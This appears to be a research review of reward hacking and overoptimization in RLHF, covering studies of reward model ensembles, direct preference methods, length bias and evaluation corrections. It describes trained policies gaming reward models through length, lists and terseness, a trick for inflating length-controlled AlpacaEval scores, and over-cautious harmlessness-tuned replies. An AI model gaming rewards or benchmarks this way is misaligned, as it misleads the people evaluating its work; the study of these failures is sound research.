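This gap between two scores is weaker evidence than the labelers' verdict on summaries, because it shows that part of the reward gain was specific to one reward model, but the replies may still have been improving. The gap could also understate the problem, because both models learned from the same crowdworkers and could share mistakes, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They also limited replies in these runs to 32 tokens, an even tighter limit than the one on the Reddit summaries. Experiments on the same dialogue data with longer replies could reveal flaws that can't appear in such short ones.

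When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different stages of training, the reward model turned out to have considerably overestimated the gains. The reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When Bai and colleagues used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations instead, much of the discrepancy disappeared. A good part of what looked like reward hacking came from a difference between the prompts used in training and those used in evaluation.

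#### Two kinds of prompt in one run

The same paper contains a small comparison across tasks. Bai and colleagues trained one 52-billion-parameter policy against one reward model, using both ordinary requests for help and prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The policy's scores rose to the upper tail of the scores in the preference data on the harmful prompts, but stayed well within the usual range on the helpfulness prompts. They concluded that the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness and probably still under-optimized for helpfulness. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure.

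They suggest two reasons. The first is that refusing is easy to learn, since a model only has to recognize a harmful request, while helping takes many different skills. The second is that crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two replies to the harmful prompts, so the data contained little information about what an excellent reply would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The policy, the algorithm and the reward model were the same for both kinds of prompt, so the difference must come from the prompts and their preference data.

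Bai and colleagues found that reward in dialogue training grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, and they note a similar pattern in the earlier summarization results. The effect of reward model size was less consistent across the two tasks. Accuracy rose smoothly with size on helpfulness data, but on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons it changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. An experiment with one reward model on each side of that jump would make size look far more important for summaries than for dialogue.

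### Three tasks and three different hacks

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran a much more systematic comparison in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). On TL;DR and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, they used rewards learned from human preferences. On the XSum news articles, the reward was an entailment model, which checks only whether the article supports the summary, not whether the summary is informative.

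The team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, with a different seed each time. That gave 25 reward models per task and size, or 225 in all.

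The 25 models in each group had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they often gave their highest scores to different outputs. Two 3-billion-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs gave the same output the top score out of 16 on 40% of TL;DR prompts and 44% of helpfulness prompts. For models from the same pretraining run, the rates were 57% and 55%, and chance agreement would be about 6%.

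As a result, part of any reward gain appears only when the model that chose the responses also scores them. With best-of-32 and 3-billion-parameter models, the gain measured by reward models from other pretraining runs was 76% as large on TL;DR and 81% as large on helpfulness. These similar figures suggest that the problem is general, at least for rewards learned from human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues also argue that Bai and colleagues' two-halves test probably understated reward hacking, because its two reward models shared the same pretraining.

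#### What the policies learned to do

The policies exploited different features on each task. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways the outputs had drifted far from both the starting policy and the training data, then tracked those features through PPO training with 770-million-parameter reward models.

| Task | Source of reward | Output limit | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Human choices between summaries | 128 tokens | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of characters shared with the post |
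| Helpfulness | Crowdworkers' choices between replies | 256 tokens | Replies containing a list rose from about 8% to about 50% |
| XSum | Entailment model | 64 tokens | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

The comparison between TL;DR and XSum is the most informative, because both tasks ask for summaries and both used a 770-million-parameter T5 as the policy. Summaries grew longer on TL;DR but shorter on XSum, and the reward can explain the difference. Suppose that each claim in a summary has a 95% chance of being supported by the article, independently of the others. A summary with one claim is then fully supported 95% of the time, and one with four claims only 81% of the time. A policy rewarded only for factual consistency therefore benefits from making fewer claims, and leaving out numbers is an easy way to do that. The limit on output length can't explain the difference,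 since a short summary was already well under the XSum limit.

Anyone who studied only TL;DR might conclude that reward hacking makes language models verbose. On XSum, the same training method made them terse.

The hacks also differed in whether the preference data favored them. In the TL;DR comparisons, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so training exaggerated a real but small tendency. In the helpfulness data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, at roughly 8%, yet training against three of the five reward models in an ensemble, or against the ensemble as a whole, raised the share of replies with lists to about half. Checking the preference data for obvious biases would have given some warning of the TL;DR hack but no warning of the list hack.

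The details warrant some caution. The copying measure counts characters, so longer summaries would raise it even if the policy copied at the same rate. The researchers chose which features to track by inspecting the outputs, and they report different features for different tasks, so lists may also have become more common in tasks where they weren't counted. The helpfulness policy was a different model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Nobody asked people whether the lists or the shorter news summaries were worse. Some replies might well benefit from a list, although it seems unlikely that half of them would.

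Output limits matter here too. Outputs on TL;DR might not have been able to double in length under Stiennon and colleagues' tighter limit, and the 32-token replies in Bai and colleagues' robustness runs would have had little room for a list.

#### Where ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues then tested whether combining reward models would prevent the hacking. They compared ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model, T5-XXL.

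With best-of-64 on TL;DR and 3-billion-parameter models, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's outputs 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of reward models that shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of separately pretrained ones raised it to 90%. With best-of-32 on helpfulness, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The order was the same on both tasks, but separate pretraining made less difference on helpfulness.

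PPO moves the policy much further than best-of-n does, and the evaluator's score sometimes fell under PPO. The next table shows the T5-XXL evaluator's scores as Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. A policy was overoptimized if its score at the weakest penalty is below its highest score. Scores are comparable within a task but not between tasks. Each ensemble in the table averages the scores of five reward models from different pretraining runs.

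| Reward used in training | TL;DR, highest score | TL;DR, weakest penalty | Helpfulness, highest score | Helpfulness, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, 220 million | −0.40 | −1.78 | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble, 220 million | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Single model, 770 million | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Ensemble, 770 million | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Single model, 3 billion | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
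| Ensemble, 3 billion | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The broad pattern is the same on summaries and dialogue. Small reward models led to a steep fall, larger ones to a slight fall or none, and ensembles did better than single models of the same size. These results, from human preference data on two tasks, support Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies lead to less overoptimization. The weakest penalty was 0.01 in most rows, but 0.025 for the smaller reward models on helpfulness, so the table can't show which task is more prone to overoptimization.

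On XSum, ensembles brought only small gains, and it made little difference whether their members shared a pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that short outputs are a simple way to earn a reward based only on factual consistency, and that combining reward models changes little because they all score such outputs highly.

The conjecture fits the drop in length, but the accuracy figures allow another explanation. The 3-billion-parameter entailment models were right on about 91% of held-out examples, compared with about 70% for the preference models. Two models that are each wrong 9% of the time can disagree on at most 18% of yes-or-no judgments, so an ensemble of entailment models may have had less disagreement to use. Measuring how often the entailment models agree on the policy's own outputs would help separate the two explanations.

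T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was evaluating, so it could share their mistakes. As a check, the team also used PaLM 2-Large, a general language model not trained on that data, to compare outputs on TL;DR and helpfulness. Ensembles again beat single models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking after PPO, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. The team only had the resources to run this check on the 3-billion-parameter reward models, which appear the most resistant to overoptimization in the table. That apparent resistance may partly reflect the choice of evaluator.

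#### Why the simulation looked more favourable

These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, who eliminated overoptimization on AlpacaFarm prompts by combining a conservative ensemble with a small KL penalty. Conservative rules also had little advantage here. Taking the lowest of the five scores generally did worse than the alternatives, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

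Several differences could account for this. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold reward model, which conceals any errors it shares with the proxies, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people. Coste and colleagues also measured reward and KL divergence during a single training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength. A longer run gives the policy more opportunity to exploit a flaw in the reward. The prompts and models also differed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

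The hacks suggest that human labels matter a great deal. On all three tasks, the ensemble followed the same trend as its members. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty usefully near the boundary between good and bad examples, but can be confidently wrong far from the training data. Once a policy moves that far from the data, all five reward models may extrapolate in the same direction.

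### Training without a separate reward model

PPO and best-of-n need a reward model, but many developers have instead adopted methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether these methods overoptimize too.

These methods start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

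r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Every policy therefore implies a reward, and the extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both responses share a prompt. Let m be the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The three methods in the study train the policy to minimize different functions of m:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO): −log σ(m)
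- Identity preference optimization (IPO): (m − 1)²
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC): max(0, 1 − m)

The DPO loss keeps falling as m grows, so it always favors pushing the two responses further apart. The IPO loss is lowest at m = 1. With β = 0.1, reaching m = 1 means making the preferred response about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 7. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

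Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR comparisons. They ran each of the three methods with seven values of β. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset, and used the models' win rate in place of a gold reward model's score.

With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Many runs peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. This effect of model size differs from Gao and colleagues' result with PPO, where policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same divergence. In the direct methods, though, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy also means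 a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls in d, but they don't favour one of these two formulas over the other.

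#### Length and other causes

The team also measured how far length alone could account for the implied reward. They generated summaries from each model and fitted the regression

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = γ·(length of y) + error.

A high R² means that a summary's length largely determines how much training has raised or lowered its probability. R² was highest for the smallest model and for models that had to stay close to the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features such as length.

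The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized, perhaps more severely, when its training included a penalty on length, so length was not the whole problem. As with the list-format replies in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, removing one exploitable feature left others.

A general explanation for the decline is that preference pairs constrain the policy very loosely. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B, so a policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even if C is nonsense.

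Rafailov and colleagues showed the same effect in a small artificial environment, a tree of choices with a single preference between two paths. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths absent from the training data, so the effect doesn't require Reddit posts or even language. The amount of damage should still depend on the task, because a set of preference pairs covers a larger share of the plausible responses when those responses are short and similar.

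#### How general the result is

The paper's main experiments all use TL;DR. To show that the trends are not specific to one model or dataset, Rafailov and colleagues added an appendix with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The appendix covers DPO and SLiC but not IPO.

The appendix is reasonable evidence that win rates can rise and fall outside TL;DR, but much weaker evidence for the paper's more specific findings. It covers only one model size and omits IPO, so it cannot show whether larger models resist overoptimization on dialogue or whether IPO keeps its advantage there. It also has no regression on length. Because the model and the data changed together, we could not attribute any difference from the TL;DR curves to either one.

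Rafailov and colleagues state in their paper's checklist that they did not repeat any configuration with a different random seed, because of the cost. They judged each configuration on 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone. The overall hump is unlikely to be due to chance because it appears across many configurations. But chance could explain small differences between methods or the exact location of a peak, as the variation among Coste and colleagues' proxies suggests.

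Across these studies, accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a reward will behave under optimization, and this does not seem to be limited to one task. On TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was almost unrelated to win rate. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy preferred different outputs, on both summaries and dialogue.

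### Many kinds of prompt in one training run

Large developers usually train on a mixture of tasks. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such runs at ByteDance, with models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. The prompts included mathematics, code, instruction-following and creative writing. When the team added five million new prompts to the original million, performance didn't improve, and test scores began to decline after about 3,500 training steps.

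The reward depended on the type of prompt. For some tasks, such as programming, a verifier checked the response directly, for instance by running the code. For other reasoning tasks, a language model compared the response with a known correct answer. Creative writing and similar tasks have no correct answer. For these, the starting model produced several responses, an ordinary reward model chose the best one, and a language model compared the response being scored with it.

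On held-out tests, scores on tasks with a verifier improved throughout training. Scores on tasks with a known answer improved until about step 2,800, and scores on the remaining tasks improved until about step 2,100, after which they declined. On this evidence, code was the least prone to reward hacking and creative writing the most.

The paper is inconsistent about mathematics. Shen and colleagues first list it among the abilities that rose and then fell because of reward hacking, but a few pages later they report that scores in mathematics and coding rose steadily throughout the first run. A late and shallow decline might fit both descriptions, but they don't reconcile the two. Citing the paper as evidence that mathematics is immune to reward hacking would be unwise.

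A more basic difficulty is that the type of task and the type of reward changed together. Programming had a verifier and creative writing did not, so the experiment cannot show whether code is inherently harder to hack or whether running the code is a better reward. Training one policy on programming problems with a learned reward model and another with program tests would separate the two explanations. A single policy also learned all the tasks at once, so a decline in creative writing might partly be a side effect of training on something else.

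Shen and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in wording. The verifier and the judge with a known answer could give clearly different scores to similar responses, such as two solutions that differ in one step. The judge without a known answer gave similar responses almost the same score, and mainly distinguished those that differed a lot. With that judge, a policy can raise its reward most easily through large, visible changes in style. This would help explain why open-ended tasks produced hacks such as longer summaries and more lists in the earlier experiments, although they did not test that connection.

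They also found that the judge rated the model's response above the reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts. When people inspected the high-scoring responses, many were worse than the reference, and the responses with the highest scores showed the worst hacking. The team therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. Together with an early emphasis on mathematics and code, this raised the larger model's overall score in a human evaluation from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the prompts gave worse results. So even within one subject, some prompts are much easier to hack than others, and a benchmark's average depends on how many of each it contains.

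### The tasks in recent papers

TL;DR summarization and general dialogue are still standard test cases for new remedies. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a reward model that also reads the policy's internal activations and keeps learning during training. They tested it on only these two tasks. For dialogue, they trained on a public set of chat preferences and evaluated on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Win rates rose by 5.2 to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3% on TL;DR. The response limit was 512 tokens in dialogue and 50 in summarization.

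Huang and colleagues mention length, formatting and emojis as features that policies exploit. Their method updates the reward model on pairs of the responses it has just scored highest and lowest. If the reward model mistakenly favours lists, training on those pairs will reinforce the error. Improved win rates on two familiar tasks don't rule this out, and neither task has the opposite pressure of one like XSum, where the easiest hack is to write less.

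Some recent work is broader. Hsu and colleagues tested their 2026 selection method on mathematics and chemistry as well as general instructions, and Raychev and colleagues studied story writing. But these papers also differ in their models, rewards and evaluators. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment is still unusual in training many reward models by the same method on each of several tasks, though its XSum reward came from a different kind of data.

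## Output length in question answering, summarization and chat

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the same training method lengthened Reddit summaries but shortened news summaries, which were trained with a factuality reward. Length is easy to count and grows in many RLHF runs, so it has become the standard example of a feature that policies exploit. But longer answers can also be better, and how often they are depends on the task.

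### When a longer answer is a better one

Someone who asks why a program crashes may need a diagnosis, a corrected line of code and a warning about side effects, and an answer that leaves one of these out is worse. By contrast, a correct solution to a grade-school arithmetic problem stays correct whether it takes 50 words or 500, so its length is at most a cue that the writer took some care.

In most chat requests, added length can be partly a real gain and partly padding. For example, an extra paragraph can add two facts the reader wanted and three they didn't need. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a model's win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it grows with length.

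On some tasks the better answer tends to be shorter. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data and found a correlation of about −0.3 between its scores and response length, presumably because a brief refusal is often harmless. PPO training against that reward model did not lengthen the outputs.

Length can also correlate with a virtue unrelated to detail. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length on this task could therefore favor flattery.

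### How much of the reward gain is length

Singhal and colleagues ran the main controlled study of length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on WebGPT's open questions, Stack Exchange's technical questions ("Stack") and RLCD's conversations, with a separate reward model for each task. Outputs grew longer on all three tasks.

To find out how much of the higher reward came from longer outputs, they sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training in each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bucket.

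Suppose answers fall into two buckets, short ones that score 0 and long ones that score 1. Before training, a model writes 80 short answers and 20 long ones, for an average reward of 0.20. After training, it writes 20 short and 80 long, and answers in each bucket score 0.1 higher. The new average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.90, so the total gain is 0.70. The gain within each bucket is only 0.1, so 14% of the improvement is not due to length. The other 86% comes from writing more long answers and fewer short ones.

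The measured shares differed greatly between tasks. The last column comes from runs with a KL penalty three times as strong.

| Task | Average tokens before and after | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Share not due to length | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |

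The 2% figure for WebGPT is less exact than it looks. Few of the trained model's outputs were as short as the starting model's, so the comparison could use only the few length buckets that contained both. With the stronger KL penalty, the two models' output lengths were closer and the share rose to 15%, but the order of the three tasks stayed the same.

The measure also does not distinguish padding from useful content. If a policy adds a useful second paragraph, its answer moves to a higher bucket, and the measure attributes all the reward for that paragraph to length. A low share shows that reward rose with length, but the longer answers may still have been better.

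Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons why Stack stands out. Its answers were already close to the 256-token limit before training, so the policy could gain little by writing more. Technical questions may also give a reward model more to base its scores on besides length.

There is some evidence for both explanations. Stack outputs tended to run on without end after PPO, which suggests that the limit was restricting their length. But one change to the preference data produced shorter and better answers on Stack and on no other task, so the Stack reward model could evidently learn something besides length. The design can't separate the two explanations, because Stack differs from the other tasks in both starting length and subject matter. Repeating the Stack run with a 1,000-token limit would help. If the share then fell toward RLCD's 27%, the limit would explain most of the difference.

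### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues next discarded the learned reward model and trained with a reward that only counts tokens:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens both earn 0.5. They also tried a baseline with no training at all, which draws eight answers from the starting model and keeps the longest. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each method's outputs with ordinary outputs from the starting model.

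| Task | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on every task, so a win rate of 58% over the starting model is poor evidence that a reward model has learned what people value.

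The last column supports the conclusion that annotators simply favor long answers, but only on Stack. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the answers from length-only training, yet it won only about half the time, so length-only training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is the cause. It discourages rambling or repetitive text, which is improbable under the starting model, so the easiest way left to reach the target length may be to write more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but stayed at 58% on Stack.

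### Seven corrections on three tasks

The preference data only mildly favor longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. WebGPT has the weakest imbalance but the strongest dependence on length, so the imbalance alone does not explain that dependence.

To look for another cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked its training pairs over several epochs. For most pairs, the model gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When it ranked a pair confidently and correctly, people had mostly preferred the longer answer. When it was confident but wrong, they had mostly preferred the shorter one. The reward models seem to have learned to favor length from a small set of easy pairs, and to have learned little from the rest. WebGPT's reward model ranked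 only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, not far above the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer.

They then tried seven corrections. Four changed PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalizing length, or leaving overlong outputs out of training. The other three changed the preference data. One balanced the pairs so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. Another taught relevance by adding pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. The last kept only pairs that had been hard for the reward model. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO.

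| Correction | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 50% | 94, 50% | 257, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 97, 43% | 250, 45% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 82, 41% | 249, 46% |
| Length penalty | Training failed | 72, 44% | Training failed |
| Long outputs left out | 127, 48% | Training failed | Training failed |
| Balanced pairs | No result given | 82, 44% | 148, 57% |
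| Added pairs | 139, 49% | 112, 44% | 256, 58% |
| Hard pairs only | 141, 44% | 97, 50% | 244, 44% |

No correction worked on all three tasks. Rescaling the rewards nearly halved the length on WebGPT with no measurable drop in win rate, given a standard error of about 2 points on 500 prompts, but it did clear harm on RLCD. Balancing the pairs worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and still beat ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's correlation with length but left its accuracy at only 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Someone who tested balancing only on Stack could have concluded that it solves length bias.

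### Correcting the evaluation

Length also affects scores on benchmarks that compare finished models. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model, also a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

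Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. It begins by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. φ measures how much length helps this model. γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty matters for this model. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect.

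The difficulty values come from a joint fit across all models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model does not change the existing scores. The last step removes the length term and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

For example, suppose θ = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and the last term is zero for a given instruction. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 40% to 55%.

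After the correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with public votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The size of that improvement is uncertain (p = 0.07), and Dubois and colleagues concede that surface features may sway Arena's voters too.

The regression created a new loophole. A developer can cut bad answers to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the bad answers' losses to their shortness. GPT-4 outputs shortened this way scored 3.7% on ordinary AlpacaEval but 25.9% after the length correction. Adding a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

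The method assumes that a fair comparison is one at equal length. It also uses a single φ for all of a model's answers, so a request for a detailed travel plan gets the same kind of adjustment as a request for the name of a capital city. If longer travel plans win because they are more complete, the correction removes credit for completeness along with credit for padding. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, where the assumption seems to do more good than harm on average. We can't infer from this that it would do the same on Stack Exchange questions.

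Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, write the desired length into the prompt and train models to respect it. This makes length part of the task, so nobody has to assume how long a good answer should be.

### Correcting the training

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, change how the model learns. They subtract α from the usual objective for each token of the response. The reward that a DPO policy implies then gains an extra term, α|y|, where |y| is the response's length. With m again standing for the ordinary DPO margin between the preferred and the rejected response, the new loss is

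−log σ(m + α(|y_preferred| − |y_rejected|)).

At the start of training, m is zero, and the loss weights each pair's gradient by one minus the value of σ. Suppose α = 0.01. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the value of σ is σ(1) = 0.73, so the weight is 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. A pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter therefore gets 2.7 times as much weight as one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer.

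Park and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on TL;DR, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 against 75.7 tokens in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average. The correction brought lengths back close to those of the starting model. The win rate judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

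Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if β is large, but a large β limits every other change to the model too. The benefit of the correction was clearer when both methods produced answers of the same average length. Corrected models then had win rates almost 20% higher than ordinary DPO on dialogue and almost 15% higher on TL;DR.

The length bias was hard to detect before training finished. The reward implied by the DPO policy had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. In a later regression on TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar dependence on length, which varied with model size.

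This method applies the same penalty, α, to each extra token on every prompt, and someone has to choose its value. In one experiment, Park and colleagues used α = 0.01 for dialogues and 0.05 for summaries. On a mixture of tasks, any single value would be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

### Length bias since 2025

Length growth persists in chat training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that draws several responses to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. Average length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's correction, length stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra text was unnecessary on this benchmark.

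Checklists can encourage length too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, using a language model to grade answers against criteria written for each prompt. Every criterion in their data had a positive weight, so covering another point could raise the reward, while an irrelevant or false addition did not lower it unless it made some criterion fail. Most of the gains came on criteria that can be met by including something, and answers that gained on them tended to be longer and to contain more claims. Judges who did not see the checklist preferred the starting model. The link between length and lower quality is only a correlation in this study.

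Length bias has reversed in some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. It paired an incorrect answer of about 180 words first with a correct answer of similar length, then with a wordier version of the correct answer, at about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

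The overshoot may be specific to mathematics. One of the newer reward models that penalized wordy math solutions still tended to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, a mixed benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Some of that correlation could be legitimate, since the better responses there may be longer. Either way, testing this model on only one of these benchmarks would give a misleading picture of how length affects its scores on the other.

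Corrections for length bias also depend on the task. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. When they compared answers within each prompt, the four newer reward models now favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval, while all five favored longer ones on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

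Fein and colleagues instead found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates wordy from concise answers, and removed it. This brought the within-prompt correlation close to zero on both benchmarks. For AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from that benchmark's prompts rather than reusing the one from mathematics.

A correction that shortens answers can also make them less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. As they raised the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model expressed more confidence in its answers. Runs without the penalty showed no such decline in accuracy, so the penalty caused it. Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam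 MMLU didn't change, so a check for side effects that used only MMLU would have missed the decline.

### Length in training for reasoning

When models train on mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the answer matches an answer key, not on the response's length. Responses still grew steadily during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this growth to the training algorithm, though many researchers had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to check its own work.

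GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is positive if the response scores above the group's average and negative if below. It then divides the response's contribution to the loss by its length. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, this works out to −0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, along with a second normalization that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy stayed about the same.

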